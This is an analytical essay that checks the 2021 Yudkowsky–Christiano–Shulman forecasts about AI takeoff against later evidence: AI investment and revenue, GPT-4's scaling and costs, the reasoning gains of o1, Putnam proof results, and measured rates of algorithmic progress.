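Shulman made one easily checked forecast, that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get net economic value from them. He noted that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker, had risen more than 50-fold since 2014 and that its market value was more than twice Intel's. He said that only more "crazy growth" could justify that price, though a rival might overtake Nvidia.

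The growth did happen, with Nvidia's value rising from about $550 billion in September 2021 to more than $5 trillion in October 2025. Its reported data-centre sales rose about 17-fold, from $2.9 billion in the quarter ending in October 2021 to $51.2 billion in the same quarter four years later.

Heavy chip use does little to separate the two views, because Yudkowsky said at the time that it was also fairly plausible on his. He said it had arguably begun already, and that the chips could earn money "on the economic fringes" without making core industries more productive. His example was "waifutech", meaning AI girlfriends. Shulman called the example silly, since large technology companies were already using AI in their main products, and warehouse logistics alone was a far bigger market. Shulman was right about this, and by 2025 AI was noticeably speeding up programming and other office work.

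It is less clear whether the buyers are getting their money's worth, because much of the spending on chips is a bet on future revenue. Profitable use would not settle the argument either, because Yudkowsky had said that his gloomy model allowed companies to replace customer service they already disliked with something cheaper and worse, which would raise profits a little but hardly help the economy.

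Investment is better evidence, because Yudkowsky set his $50 billion mark for particular AGI projects. He also said he would begin to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than a single advanced chip factory. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast capital spending of $91 billion to $93 billion for 2025 alone. The Stargate figure is planned spending, and Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and serve outside customers, so what counts as a particular project is debatable. But spending on this scale is much closer to what Christiano expected than to what Yudkowsky expected, though it is still far below the roughly $10 trillion that Christiano thought the whole effort might cost, including chip manufacturing.

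### Translators, cars and everyday use

Yudkowsky said he might have expected translation to bring a sudden economic gain. He had thought so since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and was struck that nothing had come of it. Shulman replied that the translation industry was worth only tens of billions of dollars, though teaching English was worth more. Yudkowsky said he would not be shocked if the next GPT made good translation possible, or if many people used it. He would be "much more impressed" if it led to significantly more labour mobility and contributed to world GDP.

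Chatbots and phones now translate everyday speech and writing well between major languages, which would not have shocked him. There is little sign of the change that would have impressed him. People who move abroad for work still need a visa and somewhere to live, which better translation doesn't provide.

Driverless cars are a better test of the argument about regulation. Waymo now gives driverless rides to the public in several American cities. It reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance, which would mean it has passed the safety standard it had apparently not met in 2021. Regulators have let it operate in ordinary cities without Yudkowsky's fences. This supports Shulman, although the rides are still a small fraction of all driving.

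Near the end of that evening's chat, Yudkowsky said that he could invent cheerful scenarios if he needed them for a science fiction story. In his example, billions of people use AI every day, and it has generated trillions in economic value. AI is now well on its way to having billions of daily users. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Alphabet said that its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users.

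### GDP and productivity

The second half of the scenario has not happened. One LessWrong commenter, asking whether takeoff had begun in Christiano's sense, saw no effect on world GDP. Another estimated AI companies' revenue at about 0.4% of US GDP, or roughly $120 billion a year, and said it had been tripling annually. Three more years at that rate would take it past 10% of today's US GDP.

AI may be worth more to customers than they pay for it, so revenue may understate its economic effect. Even so, the effect is nowhere near a doubling, though Shulman had that in mind only for far more capable chatbots. If the rapid growth lasts, it will fit his expectation that AI's economic effect would accelerate. So far, however, most of the boom is in spending on computing, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's view.

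Shulman singled out software as a sector with almost no regulation, and AI has spread through it quickly. Yet faster programming has not had a matching effect on the wider economy. One possible reason is a Baumol effect within the software industry. Writing code has become much cheaper, while work such as deciding what to build, checking it and finding customers has changed less. Shulman was probably right that regulation would leave large parts of the economy open to AI, but he may have underrated other bottlenecks.

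### Two verdicts from readers

In 2025, two LessWrong commenters looked back at the 2021 conversations and came to opposite conclusions. Both judged the wider exchange, mainly Christiano's side, and neither assessed Shulman separately.

The first commenter thought events favoured Yudkowsky. Investment in AI was growing very fast, but mostly because of speculation and spending on computing, and revenue was nowhere near the trillions. Models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and anyone could use similar systems, but their economic effects were still modest. The commenter thought most people in 2021 would have been surprised by this combination, and that Christiano should be more surprised by it than Yudkowsky.

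The second commenter had reread part of the exchange about "Takeoff Speeds" and thought Christiano looked "mildly better". Christiano had predicted more revenue and investment before AGI and a smoother improvement in coding. The commenter found it hard to be sure because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. The commenter also credited Yudkowsky with winning a separate bet about the Olympiad.

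The verdicts differ because the first commenter compared AI's economic effects with its abilities, while the second compared those effects with what each man had forecast. AI's abilities have since grown much faster than its measured effect on GDP, which strengthens the first commenter's case. Christiano himself had said that very capable AI adding little value would be a sign of the Eliezerverse.

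Another LessWrong commenter, who was critical of Yudkowsky, suggested a way to put a number on the second case. Suppose that people who expect a fast takeoff think AI's yearly economic impact just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Once the impact passes $100 billion with no takeoff, four of the six steps are ruled out, and only a third of the view's probability is left. If the rival view always expected AI to get that far, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of three.

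AI revenue is roughly $120 billion a year, so it seems to have passed that point. But the answer depends heavily on the range, which a critic, not Yudkowsky, chose. If the range had started at $1 billion, the same evidence would move the odds by only two to one.

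## Scaling laws, the GPT-4 forecast and the test for a sudden jump

On 22 September, Yudkowsky tried to forecast GPT-4 the way he thought Christiano would. He assumed that GPT-3 had cost $12 million to train. He reasoned that two years after its release, it would have earned some revenue and led to products such as Codex, so somebody ought to be willing to spend ten times as much, $120 million, on a successor. He allowed another factor of four for two years of better algorithms and cheaper computing, which would give GPT-4 "40x 'oomph' in some sense", though he did not know what that would mean for its abilities.

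Shulman corrected the factor of four to about 2.8. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over 24 months, that is a gain of 2 to the power 24/16, so ten times the money gives 28 times the oomph, which Yudkowsky rounded to 30. Shulman thought 16 months was probably a bit short, because researchers in the early years had not tried hard to use their hardware efficiently. The figure also came from image recognition, and nobody could be sure that language models would improve at the same rate.

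### From compute to loss

To predict the effect of extra compute, Shulman linked to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper found that a model with enough data and a well-chosen size has a loss of (K/C)^0.050, where C is the training compute and K is a fitted constant. The constant cancels when we compare two models, so thirty times the compute multiplies the loss by 30^−0.05, or 0.84, a fall of about 16%. Yudkowsky's original figure of 40 times gives 17%, so Shulman's correction made little difference to the prediction. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a formula of this kind get an exponent of about 0.05.

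A 16% fall in loss is hard to interpret. With GPT-3's compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76 (using natural logarithms), which corresponds to a typical probability of 17% for the correct next piece of text. Thirty times the compute raises that probability to 23%. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether GPT-4 would pass a law exam. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

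Kaplan and colleagues also expected their compute formula to fail at about the scale of this forecast. Beyond roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second), their formula for limited data gives a higher loss than the compute formula, so the two cannot both be right. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so a model with ten times as much compute would be well past that point. They said their estimate of the point could be off by a factor of ten either way. Shulman mentioned this contradiction as one reason to expect the trend to change.

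### Pennies and steamrollers

Yudkowsky said he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4's benchmark results followed the graph and yet it "somehow does not seem very much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation". He compared this to computer chips. In 2000, people were impressed by clock speeds that rose every year, and home computers had become much faster over the previous decade. Home computers did not become much faster between 2010 and 2020, but people could still make Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, appear to hold by changing what the graph measured. He thought such a break between benchmark results and apparent intelligence was more likely at some point between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than specifically at GPT-4.

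Yudkowsky had a similar worry about model size. Cotra had asked whether anyone would train a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. He replied that somebody would do it for the headline, perhaps with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network at a time. Once a model that large was impressive, people would credit its size and forget the useless models of the same size. Cotra said that such designs use far less compute, so the existing scaling laws did not cover them. She suggested betting on whether a 10-trillion-parameter GPT would do worse than the laws predicted. Yudkowsky gave more examples of how people might adjust the measure afterwards, but did not offer odds.

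He also thought that confident trend forecasters were picking up "a few pennies in front of the steamroller". Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% chance that a trend will continue to the next model, and a doubter gives 80%. If the trend continues, the odds move towards the confident forecaster by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.19. If it breaks, they move towards the doubter by a factor of 20/5, or 4, so the confident forecaster needs about eight successes to make up for one failure.

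This is a good reason not to give a few successes too much weight, but not a reason to expect a failure. If the trend holds 19 times out of 20, the 19 successes multiply the odds by about 26, and the one failure divides them by only four.

Shulman replied that people's impressions of how much sense a model makes correlate well with its benchmark scores, and he expected this to continue. He added that the scaling experiments had kept the architecture fixed, so they supported predictions only about larger versions of the same design. When Yudkowsky asked whether the argument assumed that trends continue until doomsday, Shulman said it did not. The scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, which made him fairly confident about the next couple but not about ten more. A thirtyfold increase is only one and a half orders of magnitude, so they disagreed less about GPT-4 than the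 argument suggests.

Cotra asked why GPT-3's success, with so little change in architecture, did not count in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky agreed that it was "noticeable evidence" for the views of Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had guided the scaling research at OpenAI, because their predictions of how well it would work had been more specific than his. But he added that if GPT-4 did not scale impressively, that would be stronger evidence against their theory than GPT-3's success had been for it.

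### What GPT-4 turned out to be

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said training cost "more than" $100 million (Fortune, 2024), which is close to Yudkowsky's figure of $120 million. Yudkowsky's figure for GPT-3 may have been too high, since the cloud company Lambda estimated a little over $4.6 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of hardware over a model's whole development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Either pair of figures suggests that spending rose more than twentyfold, not tenfold.

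OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute. The research group Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, over 60 times GPT-3's. If better algorithms added another factor of four, GPT-4 had about 250 times the oomph of GPT-3, and loss would fall by 24% under the 2020 formula. GPT-4 was therefore a much bigger step than the one Yudkowsky and Shulman were discussing, so we can't infer from its success how good a model with 30 times the oomph would have been.

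The GPT-4 forecast is a better test of whether loss is predictable. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a scaling law that OpenAI fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI used the law to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. It extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute, more than the couple Shulman had vouched for, but it met his condition about architecture because the small models used the same training method as GPT-4.

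OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and the researchers left out the 15 hardest problems. They said that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one task where larger models had been getting worse, GPT-4 suddenly did well. Yudkowsky was right that a loss graph is more reliable than conclusions about what it means.

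His doubt about conversation also proved partly right. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said the difference from GPT-3.5, a model it had trained a year earlier, "can be subtle" in casual conversation. People preferred GPT-4's answers on 70.2% of prompts and the older model's on the rest. Scharth (2023), in *Evolution not revolution*, called GPT-4 notable but not groundbreaking.

The difference was much clearer on harder tasks. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%, and it solved 67% of a set of Python problems, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI found that the exam abilities came mainly from the initial training on text, not from later tuning with human feedback. Yudkowsky had also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3, not GPT-3.5, and few people who used both would call that difference subtle. On balance, GPT-4 did scale impressively, and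 Shulman's side of the argument was closer to right.

### Better in other ways

A month after the release, Altman said that the era of ever larger models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Fortune, 2023). According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he compared the race for more parameters to the race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and early 2000s, a comparison very close to Yudkowsky's example.

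In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, by rewarding it for correct results. Other companies soon did the same. Developers now had new quantities to scale up, such as the compute a model uses while answering, and forecasters had to redraw their graphs. But AI models kept getting noticeably better, so the comparison with clock speeds fails in one important way.

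Developers had also improved ordinary training methods. The 2020 scaling law implied that most extra compute should go into larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares this with the "Chinchilla" rule, one of the first departures from the 2020 formula. The Chinchilla rule puts much more of the extra compute into data and gets a lower loss from the same total.

Estimates of overall algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition doubles about every nine months, with a range of under four months to over two years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate progress of 3 to 6 times a year for AI training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected several estimates for language models.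 In the table, "pretraining" is basic training on text, and "all methods" adds later stages such as training to reason.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 6.4 times |
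| Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining, another estimate | 3 times | 9 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All methods, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All methods, higher estimate | 10 times | 100 times |

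Most of these are faster than the rate Shulman used. With a threefold gain each year, his calculation would have given GPT-4 about 90 times the oomph of GPT-3, but the predicted drop in loss would have grown only from 16% to 20%.

### A sign that Yudkowsky is right

The evening before the GPT-4 forecast, Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would show that they were in the Eliezerverse. Shulman named "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems". (The Putnam is a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.) He added that the kinks had to come from a local discovery with a much bigger impact than advances like the Transformer, not from scaling up inputs.

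Yudkowsky accepted this with reservations. He doubted that a sharp drop in loss required anything much bigger than the Transformer. He had also thought that he believed in this sign and Christiano did not, so he was surprised that Christiano might bet on it. His view made such kinks much more likely than Christiano's did, but did not require them. He was not predicting them for the next three years in particular, and expected them to become more likely as the end approached.

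This partly contradicts Shah's opinion the next morning that no bet between the two sides could be settled in time. A huge kink would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky while there was still time to collect. But because of Yudkowsky's reservations, years without a kink would count only slightly against him, so Shah was right about that outcome.

### Mathematics and programming

OpenAI announced o1 nine days before those three years ended, and it is the best candidate for a kink. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. In programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, up from the 11th for GPT-4o. These are scores rather than losses, but a jump that large in four months is well outside the usual pattern.

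The cause fits Shulman's description less well. The new training method mattered a great deal, but OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more compute, both in training and while answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later, so the discovery did not stay within one company for long. The largest gains were on problems with answers that a computer can check, whereas the Transformer improved almost everything language models do. o1 was probably not the sign by Shulman's standard, but there is a good case that it was by Yudkowsky's looser one, which did not require a discovery much bigger than the Transformer.

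The Putnam results show another sharp rise. In April 2025, a DeepSeek model could write computer-checked proofs for 49 of 658 Putnam problems. About three months later, a system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, solved more than half of a nearly identical set. It built proofs out of smaller results and used a lot of compute to search for proofs, so the jump came from both new methods and more compute. Few groups had worked on such proofs before, which is the same reason Christiano and Shulman gave for the jump in Go.

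By November 2025, another DeepSeek model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the competition can show almost no sudden change in the trend. Genewein and colleagues list much harder work from 2026, including a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

Programming has improved more evenly, with no single step standing out. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, successive Claude models from Anthropic scored 49% in October 2024, 62% in February 2025, 73% in May, 77% in September and 81% in November. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Each new model took on somewhat longer tasks than the last, and the total change was very large. Genewein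 and colleagues attribute most gains in training efficiency to the accumulation of many small improvements, as Shulman expected, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the Transformer.

### Has progress sped up?

A trend can also change slope without a jump. The nonprofit METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days from 2023. The horizon therefore grew about sevenfold a year from 2023, compared with less than fourfold a year over the whole period.

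This is a real speed-up, but larger inputs seem to explain much of the growth. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth, with a range of 31% to 71%, and that more compute accounts for the rest. That estimate covers the growth as a whole and does not show what caused the speed-up.

Tadepalli notes that AI companies report faster research from using AI, which may partly explain the change of pace. If so, the change is only weak evidence for one view over the other, because Shulman and Yudkowsky both expected such a feedback loop to produce an intelligence explosion.

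The loop may not yet be strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual increase per point had been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and was rising. Tadepalli found that the conditions for this acceleration held in 49% of simulations, but warned against reading this as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of algorithmic progress, which Shulman had corrected in the GPT-4 forecast.
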